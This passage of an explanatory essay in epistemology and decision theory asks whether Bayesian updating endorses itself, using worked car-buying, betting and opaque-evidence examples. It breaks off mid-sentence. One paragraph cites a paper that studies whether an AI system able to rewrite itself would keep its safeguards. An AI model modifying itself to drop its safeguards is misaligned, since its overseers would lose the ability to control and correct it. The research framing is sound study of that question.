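# Whether Bayesian rationality endorses itself, and how agents get stuck in bad equilibria with themselves

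## Bayesian updating and what it means for it to endorse itself

A Bayesian agent gives each claim a probability that represents how strongly it believes the claim, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when it learns something, and acts on the result. Philosophers have long argued over whether people ought to follow that rule. A narrower question is whether an agent that already follows it would choose, by its own beliefs and aims, to keep following it. Epistemologists and decision theorists have given several incompatible answers. Economists study a related problem in agents whose decisions at different times work against each other.

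Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car. A mechanic will look at it tomorrow morning, and she has to decide by noon. Imagine that tonight she can decide in advance how the mechanic's verdict will change her mind. She could choose the Bayesian rule, or to be unmoved whatever the mechanic finds, or to stay nervous even if the car passes. People do have some rough control of this kind over themselves. She can resolve to trust the mechanic, for example, or leave written instructions with a friend who will handle the purchase. Which rule would she pick, going only by what she believes and wants tonight?

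### Credences, conditionalization and expected utility

Her credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability, and her prior is the set of credences she holds before the inspection. Suppose her credence that the gearbox is faulty is 0.2. She also thinks the mechanic would condemn 80 per cent of faulty gearboxes and mistakenly condemn 5 per cent of sound ones. Her credences in the four possibilities are then: faulty and condemned (0.16), faulty and passed (0.04), sound and condemned (0.04), and sound and passed (0.76).

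The Bayesian rule is conditionalization. On learning E, the agent sets her new credence in any hypothesis H to her old credence in H given E:

new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

In the procedure given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to one. If the mechanic condemns the gearbox, 0.16 and 0.04 remain, and multiplying both by five gives a credence of 0.8 in a fault. If the mechanic passes it, her credence in a fault falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 0.05. The common factor preserves the ratios between the remaining credences, which seems right, since evidence that is true in two possibilities gives no reason to change their relative credences.

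The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* adds an important proviso that E must be everything the agent has learned. It also distinguishes the rule from Bayes' theorem, which people often confuse with it. The theorem is arithmetic about credences held at one time, while conditionalization governs how credences at one time should relate to credences at another. Someone could therefore accept the theorem and still reject conditionalization.

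Bayesians use expected utility to turn credences into choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines an option's expected utility as the sum of its utilities in each possible state of the world, each multiplied by one's credence in that state. Suppose the buyer cares only about money, and would end up £1,000 better off with a sound car, £3,000 worse off with a faulty one, and no better or worse off if she walks away. Buying tonight, without an inspection, has an expected value of 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £3,000 = £200. The expected value of buying rises to £800 if the car passes an inspection and falls to −£2,200 if it fails, in which case she walks away.

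The buyer can now calculate the value of the updating rules themselves. The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes a method it attributes to Brown, in which the value of an updating rule in a given state of the world is the utility of the act the agent would choose there with the credences the rule produces. If the buyer conditionalizes, she buys only after a pass, to which she gives a probability of 0.8, so the rule is worth 0.8 × £800 = £640 to her tonight. If she ignores the mechanic, she buys regardless, and that rule is worth £200. A timid rule that leaves her credence in a fault at 0.3 even after a pass is worth nothing, because with these payoffs she buys only when that credence is below 0.25. An exaggerating rule that takes it to 0.9 after a condemnation and 0.01 after a pass leads to the same purchases as conditionalization, so it is also worth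 £640. In Brown's result, as here, conditionalization always does at least as well as its rivals, and sometimes it alone does best. I. J. Good had proved a related theorem about the value of gathering evidence before choosing, and much of the later argument concerns its assumptions.

A rule is self-endorsing if an agent using it would, by its own standards, choose to keep using it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes this idea more precise in order to study whether an AI system that can rewrite itself would keep its safeguards. In the paper, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at a later moment if the earlier agent would not prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. This definition allows ties, so the buyer can endorse conditionalization while admitting that the exaggerating rule would serve her equally well. Whether a rule endorses itself also depends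 on which modifications are available, so any claim of self-endorsement has to specify them. The buyer would gladly replace conditionalization with a rule that gave her credence 1 in whatever is true of the gearbox, if she could.

### Using a rule and endorsing it

An agent does not necessarily approve of the rule it uses. Abram Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* explains this with an analogy from logic. Set theorists believe that their axioms are consistent, or they would stop using them. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they cannot prove this from the axioms unless the axioms are inconsistent, so they rely on a belief that the axioms cannot justify. Demski similarly distinguishes a simple Bayesian, who reasons by the laws of probability and updates by conditionalization, from a reflective Bayesian, who also holds the beliefs that would justify reasoning that way.

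An agent can use an updating rule without endorsing it, or the reverse. Suppose a simple Bayesian, which updates by conditionalization, faces a decision that depends on the prime factors of some large number. It may well prefer to replace its own credences with the output of a reliable factoring program, although it has observed nothing new and conditionalization doesn't allow the change. Philosophers, on the other hand, recommend conditionalization but cannot carry it out, since nobody has the computing power. Demski uses the term "reflective consistency" only when an agent endorses the system it reasons with.

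What the agent endorses also matters. The car buyer might approve of her current credences, the rule she will use to update them, or what she will do after updating them.

An agent almost automatically approves of her present credences. As Demski observes, if she could write down a complete set of credences that she thought better than her own, she should adopt it. But she can still think that somebody else knows more. She wants the inspection because she believes the mechanic's opinion of the gearbox will be better than hers and she doesn't know what it will be.

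An agent can endorse an updating rule without endorsing the acts that follow it, or the reverse. The exaggerating rule leads her to the same purchases as Bayesian updating, but through credences that she regards, tonight, as too extreme. If she cares about being right as well as about money, she can break the tie by scoring credences on how close they come to the truth. With the squared distance between credence and truth as the penalty, she expects to lose 0.16 after a condemnation if she moves to 0.8, and 0.17 if she moves to 0.9. She might also trust tomorrow's credences entirely and still expect the seller to charm her into buying a car she believes to be faulty. In that case she endorses the updating but wants to restrict what she can do tomorrow.

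### Judging in advance

The £640 is an ex ante figure, because she calculates it before the evidence arrives, using her prior credences to average over both verdicts. An ex ante judgement settles which plan she approves of tonight, but it doesn't settle what she should do tomorrow. By noon tomorrow she will have new credences and will judge by those. *Conditionalization* raises this objection to the traditional betting argument, on which an agent who fails to conditionalize is open to a series of bets that are certain to lose her money. The paper argues that this establishes at most that she should plan to conditionalize. The distinction makes no difference in the car case, since if she hears that the gearbox is bad, she will still want what she wanted the night before for that outcome. In other cases the two judgements conflict, and theorists disagree about which she should follow.

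The buyer evaluates policies ex ante. A policy maps everything an agent might observe to what it does. Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation, so an agent following a single policy can act differently depending on what it remembers. With two verdicts and two acts, the buyer has four policies: always buy (worth £200 on average), never buy (£0), buy only after a pass (£640), and buy only after a condemnation (−£440). An updating rule is a similar mapping, from observations to credences instead of acts. Some policies map an observation to a chance of acting instead of a definite act. Randomizing doesn't help the buyer, but it helps agents like the absent-minded driver in a well-known puzzle, who cannot tell one junction from another and must treat them alike.

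How good a policy looks also depends on how the agent connects its acts to their outcomes. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence for. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The causal theorist takes both boxes, because doing so cannot change what is in the closed one. The evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is inside. Demski and colleagues cite the problem as a case in which causal decision theory fails to endorse itself. An agent that could change its own dispositions before the prediction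 would, on causal grounds, make itself take only the closed box, because that change would cause the predictor to fill it. They see trouble for evidential decision theory too. An agent following either theory may wish it could bind itself to carry out a costly threat, and then find, once someone has defied the threat, that carrying it out is the wrong choice under its own theory.

### Being in equilibrium with oneself

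The gearbox is sound or faulty whatever the buyer thinks of it, but a person's beliefs about their own conduct can affect whether those beliefs are true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is confident of buying no bets today. It would be foolish for them to pay nearly £1 for a bet that pays £1 if they buy none, because buying it would make their belief false. Other beliefs about oneself help to make themselves true.

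In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) quotes such a case from the philosopher Stephen White. A man's doctor tells him to follow a strict diet to lower his cholesterol. The man has never been good at diets, doubts he will stick to this one long enough for it to help much, and sees little point in skipping the pizza at lunch.

Suppose each month of dieting takes away 2 units of pleasure, and dieting for two months brings a benefit of 10, while dieting for only one brings none. Dieting in both months is then worth 6 to him, dieting in neither is worth 0, and dieting in only one is worth −2. So if he won't diet in one of the months, dieting in the other makes him 2 worse off. "Never diet" is therefore an equilibrium with oneself, meaning a policy in which each decision is best given the agent's other decisions. Game theorists, who model the person at each moment as a separate player,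 call this a multiselves equilibrium. "Diet in both months" is another, and he would prefer it. In the "never diet" equilibrium, he expects not to diet, and his expectation is accurate because he acts on it.

Confidence can work in the same way. Hieronymi describes people who decide to become whistle-blowers or adopt a child partly because they are certain their resolve will hold. So it is legitimate to reason from a prediction about one's later choices. In the cases that go badly, Hieronymi thinks the agent's mistake is to plan around a future decision as though it were somebody else's, when it ought to be one she can settle now. Hieronymi calls this an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

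In the diet example, if the man got through the first month, remembered it, and still wanted the same things, he would find the second month worthwhile, because he would lose a further 2 and gain 10. So his pessimism needs some support. Perhaps cravings will have changed what he wants by then, or perhaps he will lack information he had at the earlier decision, which is called imperfect recall. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for a dieter, but it isolates the problem because it can trap an agent whose wants never change.

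Demski and colleagues give an example of this kind. Someone offers an agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, red is the better choice in this one, and likewise for green. An agent that expects to press red therefore collects $5 without making any mistake in updating or arithmetic.

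The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each looks well suited to her concerns. An agent that examines its decisions one at a time, asking of each whether it would rather have done something different, can approve every one and still be following a worse policy than another it could have had. To prove that an agent which chooses each act separately would never want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first have to assume that it is not caught in a trap like the one with the buttons. They find this unsatisfying, since the agent then trusts itself only because they have assumed that it believes its own decisions to be good.

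Four answers to the car buyer's question have serious defenders. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace 2006) defends the view that Bayesian updating recommends itself. It proves that, under stated conditions, no other updating rule has as high an expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility measures how good it is to hold given credences in a given state of the world. *Updating for Externalists* holds that an agent should adopt a different rule if its evidence may be opaque, meaning that the evidence does not tell the agent what its whole evidence is. Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* maintains that a Bayesian can reasonably welcome changes of belief that do not come from conditionalizing on anything. On the updateless view, which Demski and colleagues develop from a proposal by Wei Dai, the agent should follow the policy that was best ex ante, even after the evidence has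 come in.

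## The view that Bayesian updating always recommends itself

On the most confident of these views, an agent that uses its own credences to choose an updating rule in advance will never prefer another rule to conditionalization. Defenders have several proofs of this, some concerning money and others the accuracy of beliefs. Most share a pattern that is easiest to see in an older result about whether to look at free evidence before making a choice.

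### Good's theorem

I. J. Good published the result in 1967. L. J. Savage had proved a version of it in 1954, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Hosiasson published another forerunner in 1931.

According to the theorem, an agent that will conditionalize on whatever it observes and then choose the act with the highest expected utility expects to do at least as well by looking first as by choosing at once, provided that looking is free. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that this strong proviso requires looking to cost no money, take no time and forfeit no opportunities, so Good wasn't advising anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a better result every time, since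 true evidence can mislead.

Suppose a gambler has a credence of 0.5 that a horse will win. He can make one bet, which pays him £10 if the horse wins and costs him £12 if it loses. A tipster who is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the horse is going to win or lose, offers him a free forecast. Without it, the bet is worth 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £12 = −£1, so he would not bet and would get £0. A favourable tip would raise his credence to 0.8 and make the bet worth £5.60, so he would take it. An unfavourable tip would lower his credence to 0.2 and make the bet worth −£7.60, so he would not. He thinks the two tips are equally likely, so he expects to gain 0.5 × £5.60 + 0.5 × £0 = £2.80 by listening.

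To prove the general result, we divide each act's expected utility into parts, one for each thing the agent might observe. The part for evidence E is the agent's credence in E multiplied by the act's expected utility given E. For the bet and a favourable tip, that is 0.5 × £5.60 = £2.80. An act's parts add up to its expected utility before the agent observes anything.

| | Favourable tip | Unfavourable tip | Total |
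|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | £2.80 | −£3.80 | −£1.00 |
| Refrain | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Best act in each column | £2.80 | £0 | £2.80 |

If the gambler chooses now, he must take a whole row, and the best row is worth £0. If he listens first, he can take the best entry in each column. No row can add up to more than the column maxima do, because none of its entries is larger than the maximum in its column. Writing g(A, E) for the part of act A's expected utility that belongs to evidence E, the theorem is:

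sum over E of [max over A of g(A, E)] ≥ max over A of [sum over E of g(A, E)]

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only when some single act is best however the evidence turns out. For example, a tipster who was right 54 per cent of the time would be worth nothing to the gambler, because the gambler needs a credence above 12/22, or about 0.545, before the bet is worth making. Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to tax policy. A government that can give each American state the tax regime that maximizes income there will do at least as well in total as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

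Ramsey's geometrical version plots the value of the gambler's best act against his credence in the horse. The line is flat at zero until 0.545, then climbs to £10 at certainty. Because the line only bends upwards, the average of its heights at 0.2 and 0.8 can't be lower than its height at 0.5, halfway between them. The argument requires only that his current credence equal the average of the credences he expects to have later. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) therefore extends the result to agents whose evidence makes them more confident without making them certain of anything. Skyrms extended it to any change of belief that the agent regards beforehand as learning, a condition closely related to the reflection principle.

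### Choosing a rule for its accuracy

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will conditionalize and is about whether it should look at the evidence. Brown's result, from the car example, compares conditionalization with other updating rules, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* sets out a similar proof. If the agent conditionalizes on a piece of evidence E, the act it then chooses has the highest expected utility by its old credences given E. Another rule might lead to a different act, but that act can't have a higher expected utility by those same credences. A rule's overall expected utility for the agent now is the sum of these expected utilities over every possible piece of evidence, each multiplied by the agent's old credence in that evidence. Conditionalization's sum is therefore at least as large as any other rule's.

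This leaves ties, which Greaves and Wallace break by valuing credences for their accuracy. Their proof follows Brown's but also assumes that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, which means that any agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any others.

The squared distance between credence and truth, known as the Brier score, has this property. Suppose an agent's credence in a claim is p, and it considers adopting x instead. Its expected penalty is

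p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when x equals p and larger everywhere else. Plain distance, without the squaring, behaves differently. An agent with a credence of 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 if it kept that credence and only 0.20 if it moved to 1, so it would approve of jumping to certainty.

For any piece of evidence E to which the agent gives some credence, conditionalization prescribes the agent's old credences given E. Judged by those same credences, they have a lower expected penalty than any others. Weighting the expected penalties by the agent's credence in each piece of evidence and adding them up, as before, shows that conditionalization has a lower expected penalty than every rule that departs from it on some piece of evidence the agent thinks possible. The gambler expects a penalty of 0.16 if he conditionalizes on the tip, 0.20 if he treats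 the tipster as infallible, and 0.25 if he ignores her.

The result depends heavily on strict propriety, which already includes a kind of self-approval. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, describe it as requiring probability functions to be "smug". The usual defence comes from James Joyce. He argues that an agent could learn that any given set of probabilities are the objective chances, and would then be wrong to hold any other credences. An accuracy measure that did not give those credences the highest expected score, calculated using those same credences, would permit the agent to abandon them. If Joyce is right, Greaves and Wallace have shown that an agent's approval of its present credences extends to its rule for changing them. Someone who doubts that an agent with good credences should approve of them has no reason to accept the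 theorem's conclusion.

### Sure losses

David Lewis argued for conditionalization from the bets an agent would accept. He wrote the argument in a 1972 course handout, which he published as *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 1999) after other philosophers had taken up the argument. It uses a diachronic Dutch book, which is a set of bets, made at different times, that is certain to lose its buyer money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a worked example, and the same method produces a Dutch book against the gambler.

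Suppose he plans to exaggerate. After a favourable tip he will raise his credence to 0.9, when his present credences call for 0.8. He buys and sells bets at whatever price his credences make fair, and a bookmaker knows his plan. Tonight she makes two trades with him:

- She sells him, for 5p, a ticket that pays 10p if the tip is favourable.
- She buys from him, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if the horse wins. They will cancel this sale if the tip is unfavourable.

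Both prices are fair by his present credences. If the tip is unfavourable, he loses his 5p and the other sale is cancelled. If it is favourable, the bookmaker sells him a £1 ticket on the horse for 90p, which by then seems fair to him. The payouts on the two horse tickets cancel out whether or not the horse wins, but he sold at 80p and bought at 90p, so he loses 10p on them. He made 5p on the tip, so he loses 5p overall, just as he would have if the tip had been unfavourable. If he had planned to move to 0.7, she could have sold him the horse ticket tonight and bought it back after a favourable tip, with the 5p ticket unchanged. No such scheme works against an agent that plans to conditionalize.

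The bookmaker uses no information that the gambler lacks. She can profit because he has put two prices on the same thing, 80p in his present credences and 90p in his plan. Anyone can avoid the loss by declining to deal with bookmakers, but Lewis considers it irrational to hold contradictory opinions about what a transaction is worth, however safe it may be.

Philosophers disagree about how far to trust arguments that rely on bets made at different times. An argument similar to the one for conditionalization supports the reflection principle, which has convincing counterexamples, so *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* asks whether to reject all such arguments. The argument for conditionalization also fails to exclude at least one other rule. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, describes a meteorologist who asks a friend whether a hurricane has come ashore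 in Florida. If the answer is yes, conditionalization would give her a credence of 0.75 that it hit Panama City, but her rule permits either 0.7 or 0.8. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, because her credences look like those of someone who has conditionalized on the friend's answer together with some further clue. Brown's argument can exclude her rule, but Pettigrew finds that it does so only if one values the rule by averaging over the responses it permits.

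Pettigrew and Briggs replace the money in Lewis's argument with accuracy. They also avoid relying on expected value, which some decision theorists reject as a guide to choice because it leaves no room for certain kinds of aversion to risk. They score an agent's present credences and updating plan together by adding the inaccuracy of its present credences to that of its later ones. They prove that if the plan isn't to update those present credences by conditionalizing, some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate in every possible case. If the plan is to conditionalize, and the credences obey the laws of probability, no other combination is more accurate in every possible case.

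Suppose the gambler plans to ignore a favourable tip. His credence is 0.5 that the tip will be favourable and 0.4 that it will be favourable and the horse will win. After hearing a favourable tip, he plans to keep a credence of 0.5 that the horse will win. A rival's corresponding credences are 0.55, 0.32 and 0.58. The rival conditionalizes, because 0.32 ÷ 0.55 is about 0.58. Both would respond identically to an unfavourable tip. Each gambler's score is the sum of the squared distances of these credences from the truth, counting the planned credence only if the tip is favourable.

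| Outcome | Gambler's penalty | Rival's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable tip | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Favourable tip, horse wins | 0.860 | 0.840 |
| Favourable tip, horse loses | 0.660 | 0.643 |

The rival does better in every row, but the rival also starts from different credences about the tip, which the gambler may not want to adopt. The comparison shows that his credences and his plan don't fit together, a fault he could fix by changing either. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore regard failing to plan to conditionalize as a form of inconsistency. On Greaves and Wallace's argument, it is more like making a bad bet that could still win.

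### From the plan to the later self

Given the gambler's credences tonight, Greaves and Wallace's theorem gives him a reason to plan to conditionalize on the tip. The betting and dominance arguments give him a reason not to combine those credences with any other plan. None of these arguments establishes that he must follow the plan tomorrow, after he hears the tip.

Pettigrew and Briggs illustrate the difference with someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells the tickets to a friend in the afternoon for slightly less. The person would have had more money if they had never bought the tickets, whatever else happened. But each decision seemed best to them when they made it, and changing one's mind isn't irrational. The same could be true of someone who abandons a plan for updating. It is also unclear why tomorrow's self should defer to tonight's credences,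 which don't take into account what the tipster said.

According to Pettigrew, one common argument from planning a Bayesian update to carrying it out assumes that the agent always knows beforehand what evidence it might get, that it is obliged to plan a response to each possibility, and that it is obliged to follow the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions, and Pettigrew has denied the last.

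A result about plans answers much of the question of self-endorsement, though, because that question is about what the agent would choose for itself in advance. If the assumptions of Good's theorem hold, the agent also won't want to depart from the plan after conditionalizing. Each column in the gambler's table shows the expected utilities of his acts after a given tip, multiplied by the probability of hearing that tip. This multiplication doesn't change which act is best, so the act he approves of tonight for a favourable tip is the act he will prefer tomorrow if he hears one.

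### What the proofs assume

The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, so that exactly one is true and the agent learns which. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, notes that the betting theorems depend on this assumption too.

Making the observation must also not change the outcomes. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss 2026) gives the example of someone who will be able to bet that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in it. Starting the engine to read the gauge burns some of the petrol, which could cost the bettor more than the reading is worth.

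Pruss also finds a difficulty in cases where looking seems harmless, because Good's proof assumes that an answer already exists and the agent only decides whether to learn it. Suppose a coin may be double-headed, and someone offers to toss it once more before the agent bets on it. If nobody tosses it again, there is no new result to learn. Pruss can repair the theorem by adding a third option, in which someone tosses the coin but the agent doesn't hear the result. In some physical theories, however, observing a result is part of producing it, so that option may not exist. Pruss suspects that the problem is only technical.

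In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz assumes that the agent will conditionalize and choose well, but describes cases in which it should still refuse to look at evidence. In one case, someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If she prefers the novel for its suspense, she would be unwise to read a plot summary first, even though she doesn't care which character is the murderer. Schwarz points out that by reading the summary she learns both the plot and the fact that she knows it, and learning the second spoils the book.

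In Schwarz's other cases, someone has predicted what the agent will do. In one, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to take without help. An agent that trusts her prediction expects to get $1 by choosing unaided, but only $0.90 by following a note that has a 90 per cent chance of naming the right box. In another, a predictor has filled the boxes according to whether she expected the agent to check the weather. The agent expects $1 if it chooses without checking and $0.50 if it checks, although the weather has nothing to do with the money. Skyrms had already noticed another problem of this sort for evidential decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, they would turn down a free look inside the closed box. They know they would take both boxes after looking, whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

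These examples limit how generally we can use Good's theorem to justify looking before choosing. They are less damaging to conditionalization, because in most of them the agent objects to looking, or to being someone who looks, not to how it would revise its credences afterwards.

### Doubting one's own rationality

The assumption in Good's proof that bears most directly on self-endorsement is that the agent is certain it will conditionalize and then choose the best act. Skyrms gives an example of each kind of failure. In the "wrath of Khan" case, a prisoner is convinced that his captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. The compulsive loser conditionalizes correctly and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. If the gambler expected to fail in either way, he would expect to refrain after a favourable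 tip and bet after an unfavourable one. The free tip would then be worth −£3.80 to him, so he should avoid hearing it.

Less extreme doubts can have the same effect. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth considers Ann, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or decline. If she chooses now, she declines. She could also learn the result of the first toss before choosing. The tosses are independent, so if she conditionalizes she will still decline, and will have gained nothing by learning the result. But Ann gives some probability, ε, to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case she would become 90 per cent sure that the second toss will differ from the first, and would bet. By her present credences that bet is worth −$0.50, so learning the result is worth −ε/2 dollars.

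In Neth's other example the information is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one head Ann should have a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will also land heads. She can make a modest bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, or a reckless one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes, she makes the modest bet and expects to gain $1/3. If she overreacts, she makes the reckless bet, which has an expected value of −$2 by her present credences. (Neth has her overreact to a credence of 0.9, but the two bets are equally attractive at that credence, so her confidence has to go slightly higher.) Ann should refuse to see the first toss if she thinks her chance of overreacting is more than 1/7.

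Neth proves that any doubt, however small, makes free information harmful in some possible choice, provided that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which act is best. That choice may have to be peculiar. If the gambler thought there was a 10 per cent chance of the worm, the tip would still be worth £2.14 to him, and he would refuse it only if he put the chance above about 42 per cent. But Neth thinks ordinary cases have the same structure. People may reasonably avoid a medical test, or stop checking their investments every day, if they expect to read too much into small changes.

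Ann accepts conditionalization but doubts that she can reliably follow it. She would like to be certain that she will, and Neth proves that, under the same proviso, doubts about one's updating can never make information more valuable. Good's theorem can't remove her doubt, because it assumes that she will follow the rule.

Pruss raises a puzzle about that premise in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (2026). On the standard evidential theory, an agent compares acts by their expected utility conditional on its performing them. If it is certain to maximize expected utility, and one act is plainly worse, it gives that act zero probability, so the act's conditional expected utility is undefined. Imperfect agents avoid this problem because they always have some chance of blundering, but the usual reading of Good's theorem is false for them. Pruss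 thinks one could probably restate the theorem for agents that come closer and closer to perfection. Savage's version of decision theory, in which Good worked, doesn't condition on acts, so the problem doesn't arise there.

Defenders can answer that these agents fall outside the theory's ideal. Lewis addressed his advice to a superhuman subject who never mistakes the evidence and who made every conceptual discovery in infancy. He thought ordinary people would be unwise to imitate this subject, because some of their departures from the ideal make up for others. The bookmaker can't reliably exploit people who don't know in advance how they would respond to evidence, but Lewis replied that this ignorance is itself a kind of irrationality.

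Neth disagrees, because whether someone will conditionalize tomorrow is an empirical question, and a stroke tonight could settle it. An agent that always conditionalizes and gives no probability to failing to do so can never come to doubt itself, even after learning that it has taken a drug that impairs reasoning. It seems strange to require this of a rational agent. Neth has the stronger case here, since the arguments for conditionalization show at most that one should do it, not that one will. The appeal to an ideal does protect the narrower claim that conditionalization is the best rule to plan on. It helps less with the assumption that evidence forms a partition because, as Ahmed and Salow argue, an agent with perfect reasoning and memory could still get evidence that violates this assumption.

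## The view that unclear evidence makes it recommend a different rule

The proofs by Good and by Greaves and Wallace assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. Many philosophers think ordinary perception violates this assumption. If they are right, an agent that plans to conditionalize may expect to do worse by looking at free evidence than by ignoring it, and its prior credences may imply that a different updating rule would do better in expectation.

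### Opaque evidence

*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes a visitor who is about to enter a room, where she will look at a wall and smell it. The wall may be red sandalwood, ordinary red wood smeared with sandalwood perfume, or white sandalwood under a red light. She knows that it isn't both white and ordinary. In all three cases it will look red and smell of sandalwood. In Das's version, she is almost certain that the wall is red sandalwood, but the arithmetic is easier if she thinks the three possibilities are equally likely.

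An internalist about evidence would say that she learns only how the wall looks and smells. Since that is the same in every case, her credence that it is red sandalwood should stay at 1/3. An externalist thinks that perception can give her evidence about the wall itself. If the wall is red and she sees that it is, then her evidence includes the fact that it is red. If a red light fools her, she gets no evidence about the colour, though she has no clue that anything is wrong. The same goes for her sense of smell. So the externalist describes her situation like this:

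| The wall | What she learns | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| a: red, ordinary wood | It is red | a, b |
| b: red sandalwood | It is red sandalwood | b |
| c: white sandalwood | It is sandalwood | b, c |

In a, she learns only that the wall is red. That doesn't rule out b, where she would have learned more, so she can't work out from her evidence what her whole evidence is. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) calls a piece of evidence transparent if the agent is certain beforehand that it will be the strongest thing she learns if and only if it is true, and opaque otherwise. "The wall is red" is opaque because it is also true in b.

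The internalist's description avoids the problem, but externalists think its consequences are unacceptable. Das argues that it leads to scepticism when combined with conditionalization. An infant who sees a hand for the first time could become confident that there is a hand there only if she had started with a very low credence in hand-like appearances without hands, and it is hard to see what could have justified that before she had any experience. Evidence about appearances may not be transparent either. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap can mistake ice-cold water for hot for a few seconds. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives the example of hearing a radio report without noticing the reporter's accent. To guarantee transparency, a listener would have to be certain in advance that she would notice every feature of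 her experience that she could learn about, and that she would learn about nothing else.

### Free evidence that does harm

Suppose the visitor conditionalizes. In a, she excludes c, and her credence in red sandalwood rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In c, she excludes a, and her credence again rises to 1/2. In b, it rises to 1. So she knows before she goes in that her credence will rise to at least 1/2.

Someone offers her a bet that wins £1 if the wall is red sandalwood and loses 80p otherwise. Before she enters, the bet's expected value is 1/3 × £1 − 2/3 × 80p = −20p, so she would refuse it. Once she is inside, its expected value is at least 1/2 × £1 − 1/2 × 80p = 10p, so she will accept it whatever she learns. By her present credences, she expects to lose 20p by looking first. She should therefore decide before she goes in, even though looking is free and she expects to reason perfectly.

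A bookmaker who knows less than she does can also take money from her. He gives her £1 for a ticket that pays £3 if the wall is red sandalwood, which is a fair price at a credence of 1/3. After she looks, he offers her the same ticket for £1.50, and she buys it. The tickets cancel out, and she has lost 50p.

Bernhard Salow noticed that people could use this kind of evidence to deceive themselves. *Updating for Externalists* describes his recipe using three cups and a ball. You want to believe you are popular, but your credence is only 1/3. A friend who knows the truth hides the ball under the middle cup if you are popular, and under one of the outer cups, chosen by a coin toss, if you aren't. The friend then shows you an empty outer cup. If all you learn is that the ball isn't under that cup, conditionalizing raises your credence to 1/2, whichever cup it was. Repeating the procedure raises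 it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. An internalist would object that you also learn which cup you saw, or at least how your credences changed, and that taking this into account stops the rise.

Opaque evidence doesn't always do harm. If the visitor already knew that the wall was sandalwood and wondered only about its colour, looking would either make her certain that it was red or leave her credence unchanged, so she couldn't expect to lose by looking. Das reports a general condition from the economist John Geanakoplos, which assumes that evidence is always true and that having some evidence always includes having evidence that one has it. Looking is then harmless if, whenever two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one contains the other. The full example fails this condition because {a, b} and {b, c} overlap in b but neither contains the other.

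Kevin Dorst has argued that evidence always meets this condition. He would divide the red sandalwood possibility into two versions, and the visitor would exclude one in a and the other in c. Das finds this arbitrary, since seeing that a wall is red gives the visitor no way to exclude any kind of red sandalwood wall. One could also suppose that she stops learning from her eyes when her nose fails, but people regularly rely on one sense when another is defective.

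The example depends on her knowing that at most one of her senses will fail. If she also thought the wall might be both white and ordinary, she would learn nothing in that case, and her credence would no longer be certain to rise. But with four equally likely possibilities, the same bet is worth −35p beforehand, and she would still take it in three of the four cases, for an expected loss of 15p. Das notes that looking would be harmless here for someone whose evidence always included which act she was choosing. This visitor's evidence doesn't always include that, because in the fourth case she refuses the bet, but her evidence is compatible with her being in a case where she accepts it.

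### Conditioning on having learned it

"The wall is red" and "all I learned is that the wall is red" are different claims. The first is true in a and b, the second only in a. Schoenfield proves that the updating rule with the highest expected accuracy uses the second kind of claim:

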